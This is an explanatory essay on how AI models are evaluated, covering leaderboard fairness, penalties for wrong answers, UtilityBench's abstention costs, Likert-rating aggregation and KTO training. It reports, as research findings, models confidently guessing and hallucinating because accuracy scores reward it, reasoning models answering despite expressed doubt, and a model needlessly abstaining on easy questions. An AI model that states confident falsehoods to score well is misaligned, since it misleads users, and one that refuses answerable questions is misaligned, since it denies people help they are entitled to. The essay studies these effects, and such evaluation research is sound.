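Ethayarajh and Jurafsky list fairness, along with robustness, as something that benefits practitioners but that leaderboards ignore. They have in mind the philosopher John Rawls's idea that we should judge an arrangement by how well its worst-off group does. But the people who benefit from a fair model are often third parties, such as the applicants a hiring tool screens.

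Suppose a fifth of a company's applicants belong to a minority group. Model X is right about 92% of majority applicants and 82% of minority applicants, or 0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 82 = 90% overall. Model Y is right about 88% of each group. If each correct decision is worth the same to the company, the company gains more from Model X. Minority applicants would be better off with Model Y, which misjudges 12% of them instead of 18%. Model Y is also better by Rawls's principle.

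A company might still choose Model Y because the law requires it, because it fears bad publicity, or because its managers care about fairness for its own sake. In the last case, fairness is part of the company's preferences and so, on some accounts, part of its utility. But a practitioner need not have any of these reasons. Economists call harm to someone outside a transaction a negative externality. A model's carbon emissions are another example, since the practitioner pays for the electricity but bears very little of the climate damage.

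A leaderboard could therefore match practitioners' preferences perfectly and still ignore the applicants. The paper suggests that leaderboards should report accuracy for the worst-off group, which would at least let a company see how well each model works for that group before choosing one. None of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' main index measures fairness between groups. A few leaderboards did consider fairness in 2020, such as StereoSet, which ranks models by how unbiased they are. For applicants' interests to count even when the company doesn't care about them, someone else, such as a regulator or the people who run the leaderboard, has to set a minimum standard.

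### A ranking for each user

Since practitioners want different things, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that no single ranking can satisfy everyone. They recommend that leaderboards require developers to report costs and other practical figures. They also recommend that leaderboards let each user choose how much each measure counts, filter out unsuitable models and see a new ranking.

Leaderboards have partly adopted the first recommendation. HAL and Artificial Analysis both report dollars and tokens, and Artificial Analysis also reports time. They measure these themselves instead of relying on developers to disclose them. These measures differ from the original list, which included model size, training time and energy efficiency. People who use a model over the internet don't have to train or store it, and price and waiting time already reflect much of what they would learn from those figures.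 People who run a model on their own machines still need to know its size.

Reporting measures of efficiency, such as model size, may not be enough to change what developers build. In 2020, the SNLI leaderboard listed each model's size but didn't use it in the ranking, and most of the models were large anyway.

Some tools let users rank models by their own priorities. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* offers a Model Recommender, which suggests models according to how much the user cares about intelligence, speed and cost. The Dynascore, a scoring method from 2021, lets users choose the weights in a ranking. Such tools can only use qualities that someone has measured, so a recommender based on intelligence, speed and cost is little help to a user who needs a model that is fair or easy to maintain.

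Users also have to know their own weights, and many probably don't. The paper's suggestion is to ask how much they would pay for a specific improvement, such as cutting latency from 200 to 100 milliseconds with everything else unchanged. If a practitioner would pay $2 more per thousand calls, each millisecond saved in that range is worth 2 cents per thousand calls on average. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a 2015 study by Mieno and colleagues that used questions of this kind to find out how much accuracy people would trade for speed in speech translation. (They also suggest inferring the weights from the models people use.)

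This last proposal has had the least effect on the two leaderboards. The dollar figures on HAL and Artificial Analysis show what a model costs, but not what its answers are worth to anyone. A task that costs $26.54 on Fable 5.2 is worth the money to a solicitor who would have paid $100 for the result, but not to a shop that would have paid 10 cents.

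## How should an evaluation count errors that cost different amounts?

Accuracy doesn't account for what a model costs to run or how serious its mistakes are. A wrong answer to a practice algebra problem may waste a few minutes of a student's time, while a wrong drug dose can injure a patient, but each lowers the score by the same amount. Accuracy also treats a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", since neither earns a point.

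### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose someone asks a model for a stranger's birthday. If the model names a random date, it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. If it abstains, by refusing to answer or admitting that it doesn't know, it earns nothing. In general, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing never gives a lower expected score than abstaining.

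Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use this to explain why models still hallucinate (state plausible falsehoods with confidence). They argue that a model first learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text, where some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but developers choose between models and training methods partly by accuracy, which favours the ones that guess.

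Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy, so developers don't always follow this incentive.

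Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which "I don't know" might score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some false statements might score 5 or 6.

### Stating the penalty in the question

An evaluator can discourage guessing by taking points off for wrong answers. In the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a confidence threshold. A model that answers with probability *p* of being right then scores on average:

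*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% give penalties of 1, 3 and 9.

Moon (2026) traces the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Stating the threshold in the question is new. In an earlier version of the argument, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) wrote that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm of an error, but that this was impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Stating the threshold lets evaluators test whether a model adjusts to the stakes given, without having to settle on the correct penalty. For example, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%, when the question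 included an instruction always to make its best guess.

Stated penalties can also change which methods look worth adopting. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. The method reduced errors but lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

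Those four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but other tests have found less adjustment. Moon tested small open models with a stated threshold of 75%. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The models were responding to the wording of the instruction and ignoring the number. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models answered almost every question even when the penalty was high enough that they should have abstained on most.

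Training can help models take the penalty for errors into account. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes models that became more or less cautious depending on the size of the penalty in their training rewards. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, still did better than a single model meant to handle them all.

People rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot something, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A nurse who asks about a dose expects the model to treat a mistake as serious.

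### The four outcomes in UtilityBench

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each question its own error cost, which the model isn't told. Half of its 15,000 questions are answerable and come from 17 existing datasets in fields such as medicine, law and programming. The other half call for abstention and come from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which combines 20 datasets. One of these questions asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has a prescription for 5 mg/kg, without giving the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, have no known answer, depend on personal opinion or ask about events after the model's training. Asking for the missing detail or correcting the premise counts as abstaining.

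Each response has one of four utilities:

| | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | +1 | −*L* | −*C* |
| Question that calls for abstention | not possible | −*L* | +1 |

*L* is the cost of an error on a given question. *C* is the cost of a needless abstention, which Lei and colleagues set at 2 for every question. They justify *C* by pointing out that someone who doesn't get an answer may turn to customer support or another system, which takes up limited resources.

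To estimate *L*, they used language models as judges. The judges saw four questions at a time and picked the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. They were to imagine an ordinary adult relying on the answer. There were 18,750 of these sets, and between two and five models judged each one, depending on how much they disagreed. Lei and colleagues then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise wins and losses into one score for each competitor. The competitors here are questions, and a question wins when judges consider it the more serious of two. If *η* is a question's score, its cost is:

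*L* = 2 · exp(*η* − median *η*)

This sets the median cost at 2, so an error on a typical question does twice as much harm as a right answer does good. The costs range from 0.07 to 104.7. The cost is 14.56 for a question about treating hand tremors, 4.77 for one about the legal definition of hearsay, and 0.91 for one about an organism's body symmetry.

### When should a model answer?

The utilities imply a rule for answerable questions. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected utility of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and abstaining has a utility of −*C*. The model should answer when the first is at least as high as the second:

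*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* ≥ −*C*

*p*(1 + *L*) ≥ *L* − *C*

*p* ≥ (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*)

If *C* is 0, this becomes *L*/(1 + *L*), which is the same threshold *t* that Kalai and colleagues use.

Suppose a student and a nurse both ask for the usual adult dose of a drug. The student is doing a practice quiz and will check the answer afterwards, so *L* is 1. The nurse is about to give an injection, so *L* is 50. If *C* is 2, the student's threshold is (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5. Probabilities can't be negative, so the model should always answer the student, even with a guess. The nurse's threshold is (50 − 2)/51, or about 94%. A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer the student and abstain for the nurse, although the question and the model's knowledge are the same.

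The threshold is zero or lower whenever *L* is no greater than *C*. The median cost is also 2, so this is true of half the questions in UtilityBench, and guessing is better than abstaining on those that are answerable. But the rule applies only when the question is known to be answerable. If *a* is the probability that it is answerable, and *p* is the probability of being right when it is, the same calculation gives a threshold for *p* of 1/*a* − (1 + *C*)/(1 + *L*). For the student, a 50% chance that the question is unanswerable raises the threshold from below zero to 50%. For the nurse, even a 10% chance raises it above 100%, so the model should abstain whatever the value of *p*.

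### UtilityAUC

A model can also be useful by showing which of its answers to trust. UtilityAUC, where AUC stands for "area under the curve", is meant to measure this. Each response needs a score, such as the model's confidence in it. The evaluator starts by replacing every response with an abstention, then restores the responses one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and works out the average utility at each step. If *τ* is the share of the *n* responses restored so far and *vᵢ*(*τ*) is the utility of question *i* at that point, then:

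*U*(*τ*) = (1/*n*) Σ *vᵢ*(*τ*)

*A* = ∫₀¹ *U*(*τ*) d*τ*

UtilityAUC = (*A* − *A*⁻)/(*A*⁺ − *A*⁻)

*A* is the area under the curve. *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the best and worst areas that any set of responses could produce on the same questions, so the result is always between 0 and 1. A serious mistake worsens the result more if the model ranks it near the top, because it then counts toward more points on the curve.

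Take a test with just two answerable questions, one with a cost of 1 and the other with a cost of 50. A model gets the first right and the second wrong, and is more confident about the first. With both responses replaced, the average utility is −2. Restoring the first makes it (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, and restoring the second makes it (1 − 50)/2 = −24.5. The area under the line through these points is −6.875. The best possible area is −0.5 and the worst is −20, so UtilityAUC is 13.125/19.5, or 0.67. Other behaviour would give different results:

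| Response to the low-cost question | Response to the high-cost question | More confident about | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Low-cost question | 0.67 |
| Right | Wrong | Neither | 0.35 |
| Right | Wrong | High-cost question | 0.02 |
| Right | Abstains | Low-cost question | 0.98 |

The first three rows have the same accuracy. But in their main comparison, Lei and colleagues scored every answer 1 and every abstention 0, so all of a model's answers tied, as in the second row. So the main results reflect when models abstain and how serious their errors are, and don't show whether models can identify their weakest answers. On a sample of 3,000 questions, using the models' stated confidence raised UtilityAUC by 0.03 to 0.07, so this confidence contains some useful information.

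### Accurate models and cautious models

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. They told each model to answer only if it had enough information and was confident. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on answerable questions but came 14th by UtilityAUC. Gemini 3.6 Flash came first. The published rates also show how often each model was wrong or abstained needlessly:

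| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: right | 75.0% | 61.7% |
| Answerable questions: wrong | 22.3% | 15.6% |
| Answerable questions: abstained | 2.7% | 22.7% |
| Questions that call for abstention: abstained | 62.4% | 91.9% |
| UtilityAUC | 0.730 | 0.823 |

Gemini's caution can keep it from answering easy questions. One question described two drinks as cocktails and asked what kind of drink they both were, and Gemini replied that it couldn't answer. But when the question about hand tremors left out the diagnosis, Gemini abstained while Sol recommended a drug.

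The result depends heavily on the mix of questions. Suppose every error carried a penalty of 5, close to the benchmark's average of 5.1. On answerable questions, Sol's average utility would be −0.42 and Gemini's −0.62. On questions that call for abstention, Sol would average −1.25 and Gemini 0.51. Gemini would have the higher overall average only if more than about one question in ten called for abstention. Half of the questions in UtilityBench do, but someone who mostly asks clear questions might be better off with Sol.

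This calculation ignores differences in cost between questions, which favour Gemini in fields such as medicine. But neither model seems to have been more cautious in fields where errors cost more, since Lei and colleagues found that losses from needless abstentions didn't rise with the average cost of errors in a field. When they asked four models to consider the consequences of an error before answering, three scored lower than with the simpler instruction to abstain when unsure.

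### Does reasoning help?

Four models also took the test with reasoning turned on, which lets them work through a problem before answering. All four got 7 to 18 percentage points more of the answerable questions right, but abstained 9 to 24 points less often when they should have. The net effect on UtilityAUC was a small gain of about 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Luna, almost no change for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus, and a loss of 0.06 for MiMo V2.5. Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash weren't tested with reasoning on, so their order could be different for people who use them that way.

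Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar problem in 2025. Two models with extra reasoning training abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it, and often gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models contain some internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, better training in when to abstain may help more than further training in how to solve problems.

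### The cost of a needless abstention

The evaluator chooses the value of *C*. Lei and colleagues rescored the same responses with values from 0 to 64. The ranking hardly changed between 0.5 and 4, began to shift noticeably at 8 and was very different at 16 and above. Raising *C* shifts the advantage from cautious models to models like Sol that nearly always answer. A company whose support staff can deal with unanswered questions might choose a low value, while someone who has nobody else to ask might need a high one.

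### Whose costs are they?

The main objection to UtilityBench is that language models judged the costs, and that each question has the same cost for everyone. To check the models' judgments, Lei and colleagues asked 25 master's and doctoral students to compare 1,500 of the questions in the same way. The students' ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models', where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. When the researchers shuffled the models' scores among questions from the same source, none of 9,999 attempts produced a correlation as high, so the agreement wasn't only due to both groups ranking, say, medical questions as more serious than trivia.

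This is reasonable evidence that the models put the questions in roughly the order people would. It is weaker evidence of the sizes of the costs, which matter because UtilityAUC needs cardinal utilities. In a Bradley–Terry model, if one question's cost is three times another's, judges would pick it as the more serious of the two about three times out of four. The ratio measures how consistently judges agree, which can differ from how much worse the harm is. Nearly everyone would agree that losing $11 is worse than losing $10, so the fitted costs could be far apart even though the losses are almost equal.

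The check also doesn't address differences between users, because the students and the models were both judging for the same imagined adult. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that real costs aren't constant. Suppose the benchmark gave the question about the drug dose a single cost of 10, which makes the threshold 8/11, or 73%. A model that follows this threshold would abstain for the student when it is 60% sure, although answering has an expected utility of 0.2 and abstaining has −2. It would answer the nurse when it is 80% sure, although answering has an expected utility of −9.2 and abstaining has −2. A hospital could avoid this by rescoring the models' responses with its own values of *L* and *C*, but someone there would have to assign a numerical cost to a wrong dose.

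## Can ratings of model outputs be averaged into a measure of utility?

UtilityBench fixes a utility for each outcome before any model answers. A more common approach is to show people what a model wrote and ask how good it is. Stories and other open-ended writing have no answer key, so evaluators often have few other options. They usually ask for a whole number from 1 to 5, known as a Likert rating, and rank the models by average rating.

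In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) found that the results of such studies vary widely, and that researchers seldom document the studies well enough for others to replicate. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) asked whether the averages would reflect what people prefer even if everyone ran these studies carefully.

### What an average rating assumes

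If we treat a text generator as a lottery over the texts it might write, a rating estimates the cardinal utility of one text, and the average rating estimates the lottery's expected utility. Suppose one system gets a 5 for 80% of its stories and a 1 for the rest, while another always gets a 4. The first has the higher average, 4.2. But the averages reflect a reader's preferences only if that reader ranks lotteries by expected utility, which requires the reader's preferences to satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

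| Axiom | In plain words | What it assumes about a rater |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two systems, the person prefers one or is indifferent. | The rater has a settled view of systems whose output they have barely seen. |
| Transitivity | Someone who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z. | The rater doesn't judge one pair by plot and the next by style. |
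| Continuity | If Y falls between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. | No output is so bad that the rater would refuse even a tiny chance of it. |
| Independence | Mixing the same share of Z into both X and Y doesn't change which one the person prefers. | The rater's preference between two systems doesn't depend on what else both might produce. |

People break these axioms in ordinary ways. A reader who judges each system by its worst story, for example, breaks continuity.

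If a rater's preferences satisfy all four axioms, some set of numbers represents those preferences, but the rater won't necessarily write down those numbers when given a scale from 1 to 5.

### Unequal steps

Likert ratings are ordinal. A 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be equal to the step from 1 to 2. A system can therefore have a higher average rating than another but a lower expected utility. Suppose a rater gives unusable texts a 1, and the utilities of the five ratings to this rater are 0, 50, 70, 85 and 100. System X always gets a 3, while system Y gets a 5 for 60% of its texts and a 1 for the rest. Y's average rating is 3.4, compared with 3 for X, but its expected utility is 60, compared with 70 for X.

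Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey of research on text generation in which 31 of 38 papers that used Likert scales treated the steps between ratings as equal, and only one of them justified doing so. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) lists 19 papers in medical journals that rated ChatGPT on Likert scales, some of them for factual correctness. In one, a 5 meant that the reasoning was entirely correct, and a 1 meant that it was inconsistent or had significant errors. In medicine, the step from 1 to 2 might matter more than all the others combined.

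A common adjustment is to z-score each rater's scores, the same conversion PARADISE applied to kappa and the costs. This leaves unequal steps between ratings unequal, because it stretches or shrinks the whole scale evenly. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) argues for ordinal regression, which treats the ratings as ordered categories and estimates where the boundaries between them lie. This requires assuming a particular shape for the spread of opinions behind the ratings, which is a weaker assumption than equal steps.

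Average ratings may be more reliable in practice than the theory suggests. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) compared Likert ratings with having people rank the summaries, and the two methods gave compatible rankings of the systems. People agreed little about individual summaries. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.22 for coherence and 0.27 for repetition. But when the researchers split the raters into two halves, the halves' average scores for the systems had correlations of 0.96 and 0.95. A second study would therefore probably reach the same ranking, though the ranking could still be wrong, because two groups who treat the steps of the scale as unequal in the same way would produce the same distorted averages.

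### Rounding

Averages can mislead even when the steps of the rating scale are equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a rater who rounds an exact utility between 0 and 5 up to a whole number. Suppose system X always writes texts with a utility of 2.9, and system Y writes texts with utilities of 2.1 and 3.1 equally often. The rater prefers X, whose expected utility is 2.9 against Y's 2.6. But 2.9 and 2.1 are both rounded up to 3, and 3.1 to 4, so Y gets the higher average rating, 3.5 against X's 3.

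In general, let *r* be the amount that rounding adds to a text's utility. The ratings put the systems in the wrong order when Y's average *r* exceeds X's by more than X's true lead:

average *r* of Y − average *r* of X > expected utility of X − expected utility of Y

Here the left side is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the right side is 0.3. Since *r* never exceeds 1, a reversal can happen only when the systems are less than a point apart. Gaps that small are common because a new system is often only slightly better than the last one. Rounding to the nearest whole number doesn't remove the problem. If X's texts are always worth 2.4, and Y's are worth 1.6 or 2.6 equally often, X is better by 0.3, but X's ratings average 2 and Y's average 2.5.

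These examples rely on texts close to the edge of a band. If each system's texts vary a lot, rounding up adds about half a point to both averages and usually leaves their order unchanged. The proof shows that a reversal is possible, but not how often one happens. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a scale from 0 to 100, which makes rounding errors very small, but ten points might still represent a larger difference in utility at the bottom of the scale than at the top.

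### One unacceptable output

Suppose a shop prefers chatbot X to chatbot Y, then learns that both insult one customer in every thousand. If the shop can't risk any insults, it can't use either chatbot, so it no longer cares which is better. This breaks the independence axiom, because mixing the same bad outputs into both systems has turned a preference into indifference. It also breaks the continuity axiom. X would still have the higher average rating, even if insults were given an extremely low utility, since that would lower both averages by the same amount.

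An economist could reply that the shop's real outcomes are what happens to its business, and that its preferences over those may be consistent. That seems right, but the average rating still doesn't measure the shop's utility. If one insult can close the service, the value of every other reply depends on whether the insult occurs, which raters can't take into account when they rate replies one at a time. They may never see the insult either, because someone who reads 100 replies has about a 10% chance of finding a fault that occurs once in a thousand.

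### Raters who use the scale differently

Suppose three people rate two systems, X and Y, from 0 to 100. The first gives X 20 and Y 60, and the other two each give X 55 and Y 45. Y has the higher average, 50 to about 43, although two of the three people prefer X. That result may be reasonable if the first rater cares four times as much as each of the others, but not if the first rater just likes to spread scores out. The ratings would be the same in both cases, because each person's utilities have their own zero and unit.

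Boutilier (2003) studied this problem in software that makes decisions for a user without knowing the user's exact utilities. Such a program can average over the utilities the user might have, but the answer depends on which of many equivalent scales represents each possibility. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky apply the idea to a population of raters. The quantity they want is the "expected expected utility" of a system, which is each person's expected utility averaged over everyone:

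EEU(X) = average over all people *i* of E[*uᵢ*(X)]

Boutilier proved that, given continuity, this average makes sense if everyone agrees on which outcome is best and which is worst, and if everyone assigns the same number to the best outcome and the same lower number to the worst, with neither below zero. These conditions are enough because fixing two points on a scale settles its zero and unit, as setting Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 did for the traveller.

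In machine translation, evaluators can come close to meeting these conditions by showing every rater a correct translation and a useless one. Since 2017 the WMT translation competition has used a continuous scale, given raters a correct reference and hired translators to do the rating. Stories have no such reference, because readers don't agree on what the best possible story would be.

Meeting the conditions also doesn't ensure that an average reflects how much the output matters to each person. Someone about to take a medicine and someone idly curious about its label might both give a perfect translation of the label 100 and a useless one 0. Averaging their scores is then well defined, but it treats the two as having the same amount at stake.

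### Asking for a probability instead

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose that raters do the aggregation themselves. Each rater reads several outputs from both systems, preferably for the same prompts, and then estimates the percentage chance that one system is better than the other. They call this system-level probabilistic assessment. The evaluator averages the estimates and tests whether the average differs from 50%. Raters can give more weight to the worst outputs or to the typical ones, depending on which they care about most. Votes on pairs of individual texts don't allow this, since a system can win most of them and still occasionally fail disastrously.

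The test of the method included 90 of the 100 people recruited online. Each person read 25 stories, one for each of five prompts from each of five writers: humans and the GPT-3 models Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, listed from smallest to largest. The raters didn't know which writers were machines. They gave a probability for each of five comparisons and then rated each writer's first story from 1 to 5. The brackets in the table show the strictest significance level (1%, 5% or 10%) that each result met.

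| Comparison | Expected winner | Average probability that the first is better | First's average rating minus second's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, human | Human | 42.0% (10%) | −0.82 (1%) |
| Babbage, Ada | Babbage | 68.8% (1%) | +0.64 (1%) |
| Curie, Babbage | Curie | 63.0% (1%) | +0.32 (none) |
| Davinci, Curie | Davinci | 57.5% (1%) | +0.24 (none) |
| Human, Davinci | Neither | 54.4% (none) | −0.39 (10%) |

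By Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's count, which uses the 10% significance level, the probabilities recovered all five expected results and the ratings recovered two. At the more usual 5% level, the probabilities recover four, missing the first, and the ratings recover three, adding the last. The ratings also put the four GPT-3 models in the expected order, though two of the gaps weren't significant.

The expected results were themselves assumptions. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assumed from earlier research that larger GPT-3 models write better. They expected Davinci and the human writers to score equally because people in another study couldn't tell the two apart. But they had cut the human stories to the length of the longest machine story for the same prompt. Some human stories may therefore have stopped before the ending, and readers may really have preferred Davinci's.

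The comparison also favoured the new method, because each probability drew on five stories per writer and each rating on only one. Averaging ratings of all five stories would have been fairer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that a lack of data doesn't explain the non-significant results, since they calculate that every test had nearly full power to detect differences of the size they observed. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because those differences would almost certainly have been significant in tests with that much power.

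They acknowledge three limits of their own method:

- It measures how likely a preference is and not how strong it is, so it can't show whether a better system is worth the cost of switching.
- Some raters don't understand probability or don't read the texts.
- There is no simple way to combine separate probabilities for qualities such as coherence and accuracy, so evaluators should also ask for an overall judgement.

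One check on the second problem is to ask people for both the chance that X is better and the chance that Y is better, and to exclude anyone whose answers add up to more than 110%. In a smaller experiment with images, this and the other exclusions left 29 of 60 people. Their answers were more consistent, but excluding about half of the sample makes the method less appealing as a way to represent a population.

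Averaging probabilities doesn't fully solve the problem of people using different scales. If two people put the chance that X is better than Y at 45% and a third puts it at 90%, the average is 60% and X wins, although two of the three lean towards Y. The third person may have better reasons, or may just be quick to feel certain.

### Measuring the strength of a preference

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) shows why strength of preference matters when developers train models on people's choices. Suppose two people agree that model A answers a medical question better and model B answers a poetry question better. One cares more about the medical question and prefers A overall, while the other cares more about the poetry question and prefers B. Their choices between individual answers are identical, so no training method that uses only those choices can pick the right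 model for each of them. Asking raters to judge whole models avoids this particular problem, because the raters decide for themselves how much each question matters.

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask how much people would pay to replace one answer with another. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five labellers, who took roughly 6–10% longer than for simple choices. The amounts look sensible. A full answer to a question about data structures was worth 6.34 more than the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", while a more formal explanation of "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13 more than a chattier one.

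In 401 cases, labellers also chose directly between two simplified models that differed on only three prompts. A training method that used the amounts favoured the model the labeller chose 90% of the time, compared with 83% for a method that used only choices. This is evidence that the amounts carry information about strength of preference that the choices lack.

Many of Saracevic and Kantor's users couldn't put a dollar value on their search results. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers had an easier task because they compared two texts on a screen instead of valuing help with their own work. They also never paid anything. Dollar amounts still aren't comparable between people, but Whitfill and Slocum set this problem aside by counting only the developer's preferences.

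### Gains, losses and reference points

The problems so far concern deriving utilities from ratings, but psychologists have also questioned whether expected utility describes how people choose at all. A gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100 has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = $60, but Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, point out that most people would give it up for far less.

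Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory explains this by measuring outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. If *z* is the outcome and *z*₀ is the reference point, its value to the person is:

*v* = (*z* − *z*₀)^*α* if *z* is at least *z*₀

*v* = −*λ*(*z*₀ − *z*)^*α* if *z* is below *z*₀

In their experiments the median *α* was 0.88, so each extra dollar adds slightly less value than the one before. The median *λ* was 2.25, which means a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. With these figures and a reference point of zero, winning $100 is worth 57.5 and losing it is worth −129.5. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 57.5 − 0.2 × 129.5 = 20.1, about the same as a certain $30. The full theory also accounts for people's tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes.

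If readers judge text this way, a rating depends partly on what they expected. The same summary might impress someone used to poor ones and disappoint someone used to good ones, which would make ratings from different years hard to compare.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a training method on this idea. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. It needs only a label for each answer, desirable or undesirable. Let *r* measure how much more likely the model in training is to give an answer than the version it started from:

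*r* = log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

The reference point *z*₀ is the average of *r* over everything the new model might write in reply. The value of an answer is then:

*v* = *λ*_D · σ(*β*(*r* − *z*₀)) if the answer is desirable

*v* = *λ*_U · σ(*β*(*z*₀ − *r*)) if it is undesirable

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. It replaces the original power function, which made training unstable. The number *β* controls how quickly the curve flattens, and the two *λ*s set the weight on each kind of answer. Training adjusts the model to raise *v*. Suppose the new model is twice as likely as the old one to give a certain good answer, so that *r* is about 0.69. If *z*₀ has also risen to 0.69, *v* is only half its maximum. To increase *v* further, the model has to raise *r* above that average, so it has to learn what distinguishes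 the good answer.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO performed as well as or better than DPO, a popular method that learns from pairs of answers, on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one test on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for one trained with DPO. Removing the reference point lowered KTO's score by 4 points. Other researchers have since adopted the method. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, uses it to make reasoning models more factual.

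This success is weak evidence that people value text as prospect theory predicts. The theory is best known for the idea that losses weigh more than gains, but KTO's default weights are equal. After adjusting for the number of examples of each kind, Ethayarajh and colleagues found it generally best to give good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of bad ones. They suggest this is because most benchmarks reward good outputs more than they penalise bad ones, and that tasks such as preventing toxic text may need more weight on bad answers. They also write that people's value function for text almost certainly differs from the one for money. KTO maximises something called utility, but people supply only the labels, and the rest of the calculation comes from the model's own probabilities.

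Liu and colleagues later added the distorted perception of probability to several training methods, including KTO. They assumed that the distortion has the same shape for text as for money, because nobody can measure it over so many possible outputs.

### Language models as raters

Human raters are slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use language models instead. The KTO experiments tested such a judge on a small scale. People compared answers from models trained with KTO and DPO against reference answers, making 214 comparisons for each method. They preferred KTO's answers to the reference answers 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1% of the time, a significant difference. GPT-4 preferred them 65.2% and 60.0% of the time, and the difference wasn't significant. It agreed with individual human verdicts only about two-thirds of the time.

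Newer judges do better on some tasks. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a judge decided whether chatbot responses broke a given rule. The judge agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) reports that a panel of judges matched the majority of five human raters better than the raters matched one another, with agreement of 0.72 against 0.56. That comparison favors the judges, because individual mistakes partly cancel out in a majority, which makes it easier to agree with than a single person. The sample also had only 30 responses.

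The Alternative Annotator Test (2025) makes a fairer comparison by leaving out one human rater at a time and checking whether the judge agrees with the remaining raters about as well as the omitted rater does. The evaluator chooses how much worse the judge may be, to allow for its lower cost. A judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the raters. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) applied this test to two judges, with three graduate students as raters and 50 examples per task. Both judges passed, one succeeding against two of the students and the other against all three.

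Results across many tasks are less encouraging. *AltRA-Test* (2026) replaces one human's ratings with a judge's and checks whether agreement within the group holds up. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. Choosing the best prompt for each judge raised this to 47%. A pass also means less when the humans barely agree with each other, because almost any replacement would pass.

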